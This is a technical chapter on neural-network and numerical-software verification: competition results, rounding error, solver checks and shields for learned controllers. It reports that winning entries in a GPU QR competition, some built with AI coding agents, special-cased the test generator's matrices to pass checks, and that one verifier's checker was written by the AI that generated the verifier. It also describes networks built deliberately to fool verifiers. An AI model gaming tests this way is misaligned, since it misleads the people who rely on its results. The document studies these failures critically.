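The annual competition gives every tool the same networks and properties, on rented machines of equal cost. In 2025 it had 16 benchmarks in its main track. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. "Solved" means that a tool either proved the property or found a counterexample within the time limit:

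| Tool in 2026 | Solved | Share | Properties proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found about as many counterexamples as the winner but proved little more than a quarter as many properties. Part of this gap may be because SuperSimple ran without a GPU, but the rest suggests that proofs depend heavily on splitting.

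The winner's 94% falls to 91% without the problems involving very small text classifiers, which make up almost a third of the total. The teams that propose benchmarks also choose how hard they are, and some remove easy problems in advance. The winning team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, although it also solved the most problems on the other 17. Because the problems change from year to year, the totals for 2025 and 2026 do not measure progress.

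The winner's results on individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
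| Images in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification with VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but it had only 18 problems, and some of them changed just one pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet 77 of their 200 problems remained unsolved. These smaller networks contain multiplications and other operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

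No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties. Two of the three networks classify over 95% of German test signs correctly, but α,β-CROWN found a perturbation that changed the class in 36 of 45 cases. High test accuracy evidently doesn't imply robustness, even near the test images.

### When tools disagree

A sound method can still have a faulty implementation. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the competition organisers run the network on the counterexample. If it violates the property, the proof was wrong. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

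In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave a total of 1,135 wrong answers, 955 of them from a new tool called Agate. Its developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, nnenum gave 58 and the winner gave one. The count combines false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, so it does not show how often a tool declared an unsafe network safe. For the tank, a false proof would be much worse than an invalid counterexample, because an engineer can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network.

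The organisers can catch a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. On the small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full points. But the benchmark's designers had removed the problems for which a standard search found a counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues note that unsound tools may therefore go undetected. ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so its perfect score probably does not reflect better methods.

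The benchmark SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the benchmark's 60 problems, and α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer there.

The number of wrong answers can also depend on how strictly the organisers check counterexamples. In 2025, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another because of floating-point rounding. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong answers rose from 62 to 495. SobolBox, which samples a network's outputs and can report that a property holds without having proved it, gave 437 of the 495.

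Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, was developed in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, which is good evidence that it works. But an unreliable generator is harmless only if a sound checker examines its output, and here Claude Code, the generator, wrote the verifier that does the checking. One solution is for verifiers to output proofs that a small, separate program can check. The organisers describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

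Agreement between tools offers some protection in the meantime, and running several can solve more problems. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that in the 2022 competition, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other could not.

### Compared with deployed systems

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties, but going beyond a few million remains difficult. The perception networks in the competition are often smaller versions of those used in practice. The object detector, based on the widely used YOLOv2, has a much smaller core than the original and takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, whereas ViT-Base,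 a standard vision transformer from 2020, has 86 million.

The gap for language models is larger still. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. In the competition's text benchmark, a separate model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes 30 such numbers as input. One task is to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A proof about this classifier does not cover errors in converting sentences into numbers.

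An engineer can sometimes design a system so that the network to be verified is small. ACAS Xu networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and α,β-CROWN solved all 186 verification problems for them. The tank's network must take a picture as input, so the engineer cannot keep it small in this way.

### What a proved bound covers

No formula describes "all images of a tank", so most queries cover small changes to given pictures. If each value in a 1000 by 600 pixel colour picture can stay the same or rise or fall by one brightness step, there are up to $3^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible pictures.

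But the set is very narrow. If a lamp makes every pixel five steps brighter, the new picture lies outside it. Moving the camera slightly can change the pixels along the tank's edge by far more. An engineer who proves the tank's bound around 1,000 photographs therefore has guarantees only for pictures that look almost identical to one of them.

A robustness proof is also limited because it compares the network's outputs only with each other. If the network misclassifies the original picture, a proof may show that the network makes the same mistake on every nearby picture. The tank query avoids this problem by using the measured level instead of the network's own reading.

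Researchers have tried input sets that are closer to physical changes. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the camera moves or turns, and the verifier receives lower and upper limits for each pixel. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties, but the camera movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another approach places an image-generating network in front of the network under test. In one benchmark, the generator produces a road scene from the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control its surroundings, and the network under test has to recover the distance. The combined network has only five inputs, so a verifier can split their ranges directly. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted 12. For the tank, a generator could produce pictures from the water level and a few numbers for light and fog. A proof would then cover every picture the generator can produce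 within the stated ranges, but pictures taken through a real fogged lens may look different.

The text benchmark has a similar difficulty. Its designers generate variants of a sentence, convert them into points and draw the smallest box that contains them. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box. Some points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not be a mistake that a user could trigger.

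These objections are weaker when the inputs are a few physical quantities. The competition also included networks that act as safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables. The properties to be checked cover the whole bounded state space. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six.

### Training networks for verification

When bounds on a network are hard to prove, an engineer can train it differently. Adversarial training searches for small perturbations that cause errors and trains the network on the perturbed examples. This makes the network more robust, but bound propagation may still be too loose to prove that robustness. At each step, certified training propagates the whole set of permitted perturbations through the network, computes the worst output that the resulting bounds allow, and adjusts the weights to improve that output. This makes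 bounds easier to prove but usually reduces accuracy on unperturbed images.

The 2026 competition included six networks from recent work on certified training. A picture counts towards certified accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier proves that no permitted perturbation changes the class. The tests used 10,000 pictures per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each:

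| Pictures and largest change per pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
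| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and good networks without certified training exceed 95% accuracy on it. Certified training for changes of up to 2/255, or two brightness steps, lowers accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. Raising the limit to eight steps lowers it by another 26 points, and the verifier can then certify only about a third of the pictures.

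A network with a higher certified accuracy is not always more robust. For changes of up to two steps, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many pictures for the wide network. If both networks were robust on all their undecided pictures, the wide one would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. The results therefore don't show which network is more robust, but an engineer who needs a proof would have to choose the standard one.

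## Accounting for rounding and solver error

Most of the verifiers in the previous section prove bounds on a network defined over the real numbers, but the tank's computer rounds its numbers. The solver that sets the pump's speed also stops before reaching the exact answer. The tank's specification assumes that the flow from a running pump is within $\eta$ of 2, so we need to show that the solver achieves this.

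### Modelling, stopping and rounding

Modelling and discretisation error is the difference between the physical system and the problem that the program solves. With the adjustable pump from an earlier example, the tank's level changes at the rate $(5-x)/8$. A simple solver takes one-minute steps and treats the rate as constant within each step. From level 1, it predicts 1.5 after one minute, but the equation's exact solution is 1.470. Half-minute steps give 1.484 and roughly halve the error. However, the equation assumes that users draw a steady 0.5 per minute. If they draw 0.7, the level reaches only 1.282, and shorter steps can't correct this.

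Stopping error is the error that remains when an iterative method ends early. Suppose the pump's solver looks for the value 2 by repeatedly replacing its current estimate $v$ with $1 + v/2$. Starting from 6, it gets 4, 3 and 2.5. Each step halves the distance to 2, so the error falls from 4 to 2, 1 and then 0.5, which gives $\eta = 0.5$ after three steps.

Rounding error arises because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. Extra iterations don't remove it, and shorter time steps can increase it because they require more operations.

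### Why the order of additions matters

Most programs store real numbers in floating point, as a whole number times a power of two. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits. Just above $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, only even numbers fit. The sum $2^{24} + 1$ lies halfway between two of them and rounds to $2^{24}$, so

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

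The exact answer is 1 in both cases. In double precision, which keeps 53 digits, both orders give 1.

The standard model of rounding describes each operation separately. If $\circ$ is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division and the result isn't too large for the format, the computed result is

$$\mathrm{fl}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1 + \delta) + \mu, \qquad |\delta| \le q.$$

The number $q$ is $2^{-11}$ in half precision, $2^{-24}$ in single precision and $2^{-53}$ in double precision. The term $\mu$ matters only when a product or quotient is extremely close to zero. In single precision, $\mu$ is at most $2^{-150}$.

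When $n$ numbers are added in any order, each number passes through at most $n-1$ additions, so the total error is at most $(1+q)^{n-1} - 1$, or about $(n-1)q$, times the sum of the numbers' absolute values. In the example above, the absolute values add up to about $2^{25}$, which gives a bound of about 4, and the actual error was 0 or 1. The bound depends on the size of the numbers added, not the size of the result, so the error can be large relative to the result when big numbers cancel.

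Rounding can also break a property that obviously holds for real numbers. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. It computes $x/(|x|+1)$, which in real arithmetic never decreases as $x$ grows. In single precision it returns 0.9375 for 15 but about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger input 15.00000286, because the sum in the denominator rounds up.

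### Bounding the rounding error of a program

Interval arithmetic can account for rounding if it always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. For $(2^{24}+1) - 2^{24}$, the sum lies between $2^{24}$ and $2^{24}+2$, so the result lies between 0 and 2.

As with networks, intervals are too wide when the same quantity occurs twice. If a reading $y$ lies between 4.5 and 5.5, interval arithmetic puts $y - y/2$ between 1.75 and 3.25. Affine arithmetic avoids this by writing $y$ as $5 + 0.5s$, where $s$ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The result is $2.5 + 0.25s$, which lies between 2.25 and 2.75. Each rounded operation adds another unknown like $s$, so tracking a long calculation takes a lot of computation.

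A proof assistant can check general error bounds, such as the one for sums, once and for all. Kellison, Appel and colleagues, in *LAProof*, present a library of such proofs for the basic operations on vectors and matrices, written in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). For each operation they define one version over the real numbers and one over floating-point numbers, and prove how far apart the results can be. For a matrix $M$ with $n$ columns and a vector $z$, the theorem is

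$$\mathrm{fl}(Mz) = (M + \Delta M)\,z + \text{a tiny remainder}, \qquad |\Delta M| \le \big((1+q)^n - 1\big)\,|M|.$$

The computed product is almost exactly the product for a matrix slightly different from $M$. With 100 columns in single precision, no entry changes by more than about six millionths of its value. Expressing rounding error as a change in $M$ is useful because it separates the error from the application's sensitivity to such changes.

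The theorem assumes that no number becomes too large for the format, and Kellison and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees this. In double precision with a million columns, the guarantee holds if every entry is below about $10^{151}$. They also prove that a C program for sparse matrices (mostly zeros) performs exactly the floating-point operations in their definition, so the error bound applies to the program. According to Rocq Prover's *package rocq-laproof*, version 2.0 of the library also covers C programs for dense matrices.

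Other tools work on a user's own formulas. Appel (2024) lists VCFloat2, which analyses floating-point errors inside Coq, and Numerical Fuzz. In Numerical Fuzz, a program's type includes a bound on its rounding error, so type-checking the program also checks the bound.

These libraries are still small compared with the rest of formal mathematics. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) found that only 13 of the roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean, concerned rounding, stability or the convergence of numerical methods. They are building a separate Lean library for such results, but an engineer with an unusual solver will probably have to prove many of them from scratch.

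### Proving a solver in advance

An engineer can prove that a solver always meets its error bound, or can let it run and check each answer. Tekriwal, Appel and colleagues, in *Verified Correctness, Accuracy, and Convergence of a Stationary Iterative Linear Solver*, took the first approach for the Jacobi method, which solves systems of linear equations. The method solves each equation for its own unknown, using the previous values of the others. Take the system

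$$2a - b = 2, \qquad 2b - a = 2,$$

whose solution is $a = b = 2$. The new values are $a = 1 + b/2$ and $b = 1 + a/2$, so starting from 6 both follow the tank solver's sequence of 4, 3 and 2.5.

Tekriwal and colleagues proved that the error $E_k$ after $k$ steps satisfies

$$E_k \le \rho^k E_0 + \frac{1 - \rho^k}{1 - \rho}\, s,$$

where $\rho$ is the factor by which each step reduces the error and $s$ is the rounding error that a step can add. The first term is the stopping error and the second is the accumulated rounding error. For the tank, $\rho = 1/2$ and $E_0 = 4$. If $s$ were 0.001, the bound after three steps would be 0.50175, slightly more than the specification allows. A fourth step would lower it to about 0.252. No number of steps could bring the bound below 0.002.

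In their main theorem, they prove that if a system meets a list of preconditions, a C program reaches a chosen accuracy within a known number of steps and no number overflows. One precondition is that in each equation, the coefficient of its own unknown must be larger in absolute value than the other coefficients' absolute values added together. The example meets this precondition because 2 is larger than 1. The preconditions are complicated, but a program can test them in time proportional to the number of non-zero coefficients.

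### Checking each answer

For a linear system $Az = b$, a checker can substitute the computed answer $\hat z$ and calculate the residual $r = b - A\hat z$. The error is at most $\|A^{-1}\|\,\|r\|$. If the system meets the precondition on coefficients, $\|A^{-1}\|$ is easy to bound. In each equation, the checker subtracts the sizes of the other coefficients from the size of the main one. The error is at most the largest residual divided by the smallest of these differences. In the example above, both differences are 1, and at $a = b = 2.5$ both residuals have size 0.5, so the checker can establish that the error is at most 0.5 without knowing the exact answer.

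A small residual doesn't guarantee an accurate solution. The equations $a + b = 2$ and $a + 1.001b = 2.001$ have the solution $a = b = 1$, but the wrong answer $a = 2$, $b = 0$ leaves residuals of only 0 and 0.001. Here $\|A^{-1}\|$ is about 2,000, so the error bound is about 2, which shows that the answer may be far off. The checker must also allow for rounding when it computes the residual.

Fountoulakis and colleagues give an example of what can happen when tests replace a check on each answer. In the summer of 2026, a public competition asked for fast GPU programs for QR factorisation, which writes a matrix as a product $QR$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and $R$ is zero below its diagonal. The official checker used two residuals, one for how closely $QR$ matched the original matrix and one for how far the columns of $Q$ were from being perpendicular and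 having length 1. Some participants built their entries with AI coding agents. The winning entry was 107 times faster than the competition's baseline.

The five highest-ranked entries had passed all the competition's tests. Fountoulakis and colleagues then ran them on 1,050 test cases from the competition's own generator with the same checker:

| Program | Rejected outputs of 1,050 |
|---|---|
| 1st place | 155 |
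| 2nd place | 46 |
| 3rd place | 327 |
| 4th place | 3 |
| 5th place | 357 |
| Baseline | 0 |

Four of the five entries had special code to detect and handle matrices built the way the generator builds them. One of the four processed only 768 of 1,024 columns when it detected a certain type of matrix.

Running the checker on every output would have caught each of these failures. For QR, the checker has to multiply large matrices, which takes about as many operations as the factorisation itself. Checking a solution to a linear system takes relatively few operations, since the residual needs only one matrix-vector product.

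In convex optimisation, a checker can use the duality gap. A problem is convex if the average of any two permitted plans is also permitted and costs no more than the average of their costs. Suppose a planner must pump at least 6 decimetres of water, with at most 4 of them at night. Pumping costs 1 per decimetre at night and 2 by day. With $p$ for the night and $q_d$ for the day, every permitted plan costs

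$$p + 2q_d = 2(p + q_d) - p \ge 2 \cdot 6 - 4 = 8.$$

If the solver stops at $p = 3.9$ and $q_d = 2.1$, its plan costs 8.1. Since no plan can cost less than 8, none can improve on this one by more than 0.1. Many solvers return both the plan and the multipliers used to prove the lower bound, which here are 2 for the first requirement and 1 for the second. The checker must still confirm that the plan meets the requirements, because rounding may have made it violate them slightly. A small gap in cost also doesn't guarantee that the plan itself is close to the best one, because very different plans can have almost the same cost.

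For differential equations, a validated solver returns an interval that provably contains the exact solution. It first picks a candidate interval for the whole time step, then checks that the solution can't leave it. For the tank with rate $(5-x)/8$ and starting level 1, suppose the candidate for a one-minute step is 1 to 1.5. At those levels the rate is between 0.4375 and 0.5, so the level stays in the interval for the whole minute and ends between 1.4375 and 1.5.

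The solver can narrow this result by also bounding how fast the rate changes. Inside the guessed interval, the change in the rate lowers the prediction of 1.5 by between 0.0273 and 0.0313. The level after one minute is therefore between 1.4687 and 1.4727. This range contains the exact value of 1.470. If the solver rounds all limits outwards, the interval accounts for discretisation and rounding errors, but not for errors in the equation itself. Over many steps the intervals tend to grow, particularly with several variables, because a box fits poorly around a set that the motion has rotated or stretched.

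The solver, like a circuit generator, can be unreliable if a sound checker tests its output. But the checker can reject a bad answer only after the solver has produced it, and the pipeline then needs a fallback. A proof about the solver shows in advance that the solver will produce a good answer within a certain number of steps.

### When the deadline comes first

The number of solver steps matters because the tank's computer has to set the pump on time. Suppose the readings are exact and the pump runs when the level is below 4.5. If the solver has no time for a step, it returns its starting value and the flow is 6. With no demand, water at 4 then rises to 10, above the limit of 9. If the solver has time for one step, the flow is 4 and the level stays below 8.5. The tank happens to be safe with one step, but a proof that assumes $\eta = 0.5$ covers neither case.

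The engineer can redo the proof for fewer steps. After two steps the error is at most 1, so the flow is between 1 and 3. Running the pump then cannot raise the level to 7.5, and the level cannot fall because users draw at most 1, so the property still holds. After one step the error is at most 2, which allows a flow of 0. Users could then lower the water from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 even with the pump on, so the proof fails. In the actual iteration the flow is always too high, but the bound $|v - 2| \le \eta$ also allows flows that are too low.

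With exact readings, the claim about the tank therefore requires at least two solver steps before every deadline. The engineer also has to justify this assumption about the processor and everything else running on it. If a deadline stops the solver before it has taken two steps, checking the residual will at least reveal it.

### The network that actually runs

Rounding also complicates the verification of neural networks. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. The deployed network's outputs depend on the number format, the processor, the software library and the order of additions. That order can change with the number of images processed at once, and on parallel hardware it can change between runs, so one image may have several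 possible outputs.

A verifier that uses interval arithmetic can have the first kind of soundness without the second. If it calculates $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$, it gets the interval $[1, 1]$, which contains the exact answer, but a deployed network that calculates $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ in single precision gets 0. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval can miss the network's output under any fixed rounding mode if the network may add numbers in any order. A verifier could cover every order by finding the ones that give the smallest and largest results, but they suspect that finding these is NP-hard. Exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the verifier would still be analysing the real-number network.

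They also built networks whose behaviour depended on where they ran. One recognised 98.11% of handwritten test digits in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed the altered behaviour in some of these networks. Since the networks were built to deceive, the experiment doesn't show how often rounding would invalidate a proof about an ordinary network.

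*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a simple way to prove that a classifier is robust. The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the score of another class. If the margin has Lipschitz constant $L$, it differs by at most $L\varepsilon$ between two inputs a distance $\varepsilon$ apart. The classifier is therefore robust at an input if each margin exceeds the corresponding $L\varepsilon$. This test tends to underestimate robustness, so one might expect it to leave enough room for rounding.

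A certificate computed in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions on three single-precision networks that classify digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images. For each network, a search found 30 false certificates, in which the deployed network gave different classes to two inputs that the certifier had declared safe. The inputs were only about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ apart. Changing one pixel value by one brightness step moves an input by about 0.004, roughly 2,000 times the largest of these distances. In half precision, the distances reached 0.009, which is no longer negligible.

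Murray then searched for false certificates among ordinary test images at the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3 and found none for the three naturally trained networks. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images pass the test by a wide margin.

The result changed when an adversary could alter the weights to increase rounding errors. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, yet the search refuted 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates for their test images. These figures are lower bounds on the share of invalid certificates. An engineer who trained the network can probably treat rounding as a small correction, but one who downloaded it can't assume this without a bound on the rounding error.

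### Adding a bound for rounding

Murray's remedy keeps the real-number test and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs. No larger value of $L$ would be enough, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The bound $D_\ell$ on the deviation after layer $\ell$ follows the same pattern as the error of the Jacobi method:

$$D_0 = 0, \qquad D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell.$$

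Here $\beta_\ell$ is the rounding error that layer $\ell$ adds, and $\alpha_\ell$ is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply an earlier error. In the Jacobi method this factor is below 1, so earlier errors shrink. In a network it is often above 1. If it were 2 in each of ten layers, and each layer added the same rounding error, the final deviation could be 1,023 times that error. The certifier also checks at each layer that no number can overflow.

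The new test subtracts the rounding error twice, once for the given input and once for the worst input nearby. Suppose the margin is 2, $L$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. The real-number test gives $2 - 5 \times 0.3 = 0.5$. If rounding can change each margin by up to 0.1, the new test gives $0.5 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ and the input passes. If rounding can change each margin by up to 0.3, the new test gives $0.5 - 2 \times 0.3 = -0.1$ and the input fails.

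The certifier's calculations can also introduce rounding errors. To find $L$ and the factors $\alpha_\ell$, it needs the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The square root of the sum of the squared entries is an upper bound, but for a matrix with 100 rows it can be ten times too large. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose squares the norm, and the same bound on the new matrix is still at most ten times too large. Taking the square root of that bound reduces the possible overestimate to a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and three rounds reduce it to 1.33. With exact fractions, this calculation took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray's version uses double precision, adds a proved bound for its rounding errors and takes 19.5 seconds.

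The table shows the share of test inputs that the certifier could prove robust. The last column also uses measurements from running the same network in double precision.

| Network's task | Real-number test | With rounding bound | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Ten image classes (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
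| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its images are numerically much larger relative to the changes tested, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. The network's size does not explain the loss, since the network for 62 characters has the same architecture apart from its input and output. In double precision, accounting for rounding eliminated no certificates. In half precision, the certifier certified no inputs. With 3,072 input values, as in the CIFAR-10 network, $nq$ is 1.5, so the possible error in a sum is larger than the numbers themselves.

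The older verifier ERAN also accounts for rounding, but its bounds grow faster. On four of five image networks, when rounding was included, it could still certify only between 1.3% and 70% of the correctly classified images that it certified using real arithmetic. The corresponding figures for Murray's certifier were at least 98.3% on four networks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. The comparison favored ERAN, which counted only part of the rounding and covered smaller changes to the input.

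Murray's error bounds hold for any order of additions, which removes one of the main problems Szász and colleagues identified. The certifier also rejected all the false certificates the searches found. But the method so far covers only fully connected ReLU networks, and it assumes standard rounding, which some accelerators do not use. Murray used generative AI to develop the theory and the program. Rocq has checked the proofs, but nobody has formally verified the certifier, which is about 2,000 lines of Python.

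For the tank, the output is a number, so no margin is needed. If a verifier proves that the real-number network's error is at most 0.48, and rounding can change the reading by at most 0.02, the deployed network satisfies the specification with $e = 0.5$.

### Verifying the code

Another remedy is to write the network as a C program and verify it with every rounding included. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers were correct on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and inconclusive on the rest.

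CBMC solved the most programs, 371, but reported 121 errors that did not exist. ESBMC solved 162 without a wrong answer. PeSCo reported ten faulty programs as safe, which is the most dangerous kind of mistake. The average tool solved 42% of the programs containing a single layer, but fewer than 10% in every category of complete networks. The tools also had trouble with mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, and supplying the functions' source code helped only slightly overall.

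Between its 2025 and 2026 versions, ESBMC went from ten wrong answers to none, but the number of programs it solved fell from 231 to 114.

The work also showed that translating a network can change the answer. File formats for exchanging networks don't specify the order of operations, so translating a network to C means picking one. For two of the 208 properties with known counterexamples, none of the counterexamples still worked on the C version. A proof about the C program therefore applies only if the tank runs that program, compiled in a way that preserves its arithmetic.

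### Changing the arithmetic

An engineer can also choose fixed-point arithmetic, which is easier to analyse. It stores every number as a whole multiple of one unit, such as 1/256, so additions are exact in any order as long as the result fits. Rounding changes a product by at most half a unit, here 1/512. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practically sound verification but do not test it.

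The drawback of fixed-point arithmetic is its narrow range. With a unit of 1/256, a 32-bit number can't reach $2^{23}$, so the $2^{24}$ from the earlier example wouldn't fit. A smaller unit reduces rounding but narrows the range further. The engineer has to prove that no intermediate result overflows, and a network trained in floating point may lose accuracy after conversion.

Deterministic execution keeps floating point but fixes the order of every operation, so the deployed network has only one possible output for each picture. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is then practically sound if it uses the same order, precision and rounding. Fixing the order doesn't reduce rounding errors, and it can prevent the hardware from using the fastest order for each task. The engineer must also repeat the proof whenever a new processor or library changes the arithmetic. The loss of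 speed would hardly matter for the tank, which processes one picture a minute on one computer.

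## Enforcing the property at run time with a shield

An engineer who retrains a network needs a new proof for each version, and for a large network the verifier may never find one. It can then be easier to check each action when the network proposes it. Whether it is safe to switch off the tank's pump depends on the water level and the demand, not on the network's parameters.

Suppose a learned policy, a rule that picks an action from the current observations, now switches the pump. The engineer trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts the policy to earn more of a numerical reward. Here, the policy earns reward for pumping when electricity is cheap. A shield sits between the policy and the pump and replaces any command that could lead to a violation.

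A policy that does well in tests may still need a shield. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies for Particle World, a simulation in which an agent must reach a target without hitting obstacles. The five best had no collisions in 100 random trials, but for each one a verifier found inputs on which it would collide. None of the hundreds of policies they analysed was safe on every input.

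### From a winning region to a shield

We assume for now that the shield receives the exact level $x$. A pump command is safe if it keeps the next level in the tank's winning region $W$ however much users draw. We calculated earlier that $W$ is the whole band from 1 to 9, and that the pump must run when the level is below 2 and stay off when it is above 7.

At a level of 1.5, the policy outputs "off" because electricity is expensive. If users then drew 1, the level would fall to 0.5, so the shield switches the pump on instead and the level ends between 2.5 and 3.5. At a level of 5, the shield would allow either command.

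Every safe command keeps the level in $W$, and every level in $W$ has at least one safe command. The level therefore never leaves the band, whatever command the policy outputs. This argument doesn't depend on the network, so it still holds after retraining.

A shield that checks only the next step, without a winning region, can accept a command that leaves it with no safe command a step later. Suppose users can draw up to 3 per step. At level 4, the shield accepts "off" because the next level can't be below 1. But if the level does fall to 1, another draw of 3 takes it to 0 even with the pump on.

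Lists of safe actions work for safety properties but not for liveness properties. In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) first compute a permissive strategy, which contains many ways of meeting the specification, and then let a learning algorithm choose among them. In one of their examples, the system must eventually move to a second state but earns a reward of 10 for each step it stays in the first. Any strategy that moves can be improved by waiting longer, so there is no best one. The system can wait any finite number of steps without violating the specification, but it can't wait forever. For specifications like this, their method still guarantees correctness, but the learned strategy may not earn the highest possible reward.

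### Before the choice, after it, or by switching

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) describes two ways to connect a shield. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield checks the action the policy chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe.

The difference matters when several actions are safe. Suppose the pump also had a half-speed setting that adds 1. At level 1.5, both half speed and full speed are safe. With a pre-shield, the policy could choose the cheaper one. With a post-shield, the policy might propose "off", and the shield would then use its rule to choose between the other two. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) notes that a post-shield needs no more information than a pre-shield, since it can return one action from the same list of safe actions. To interfere as little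 as possible, a post-shield should keep the proposed action whenever that action is on the list.

A post-shield is easier to add to a finished policy, because the policy doesn't have to accept a list of safe actions. The advantage of a pre-shield is that the policy tries only safe actions during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes this as learning in a new environment without the unsafe actions. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports a comparison in which pre-shielded agents did better than post-shielded ones.

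Another option is to switch to a simple backup controller, an arrangement known as a Simplex architecture. The tank's backup could run the pump when the level is below 4.5 and leave it off otherwise. We can easily prove that this rule keeps the level between 3.5 and 6.5 once the level is in that range. The policy may control the pump as long as the next level is certain to stay in the range. Otherwise, the backup decides.

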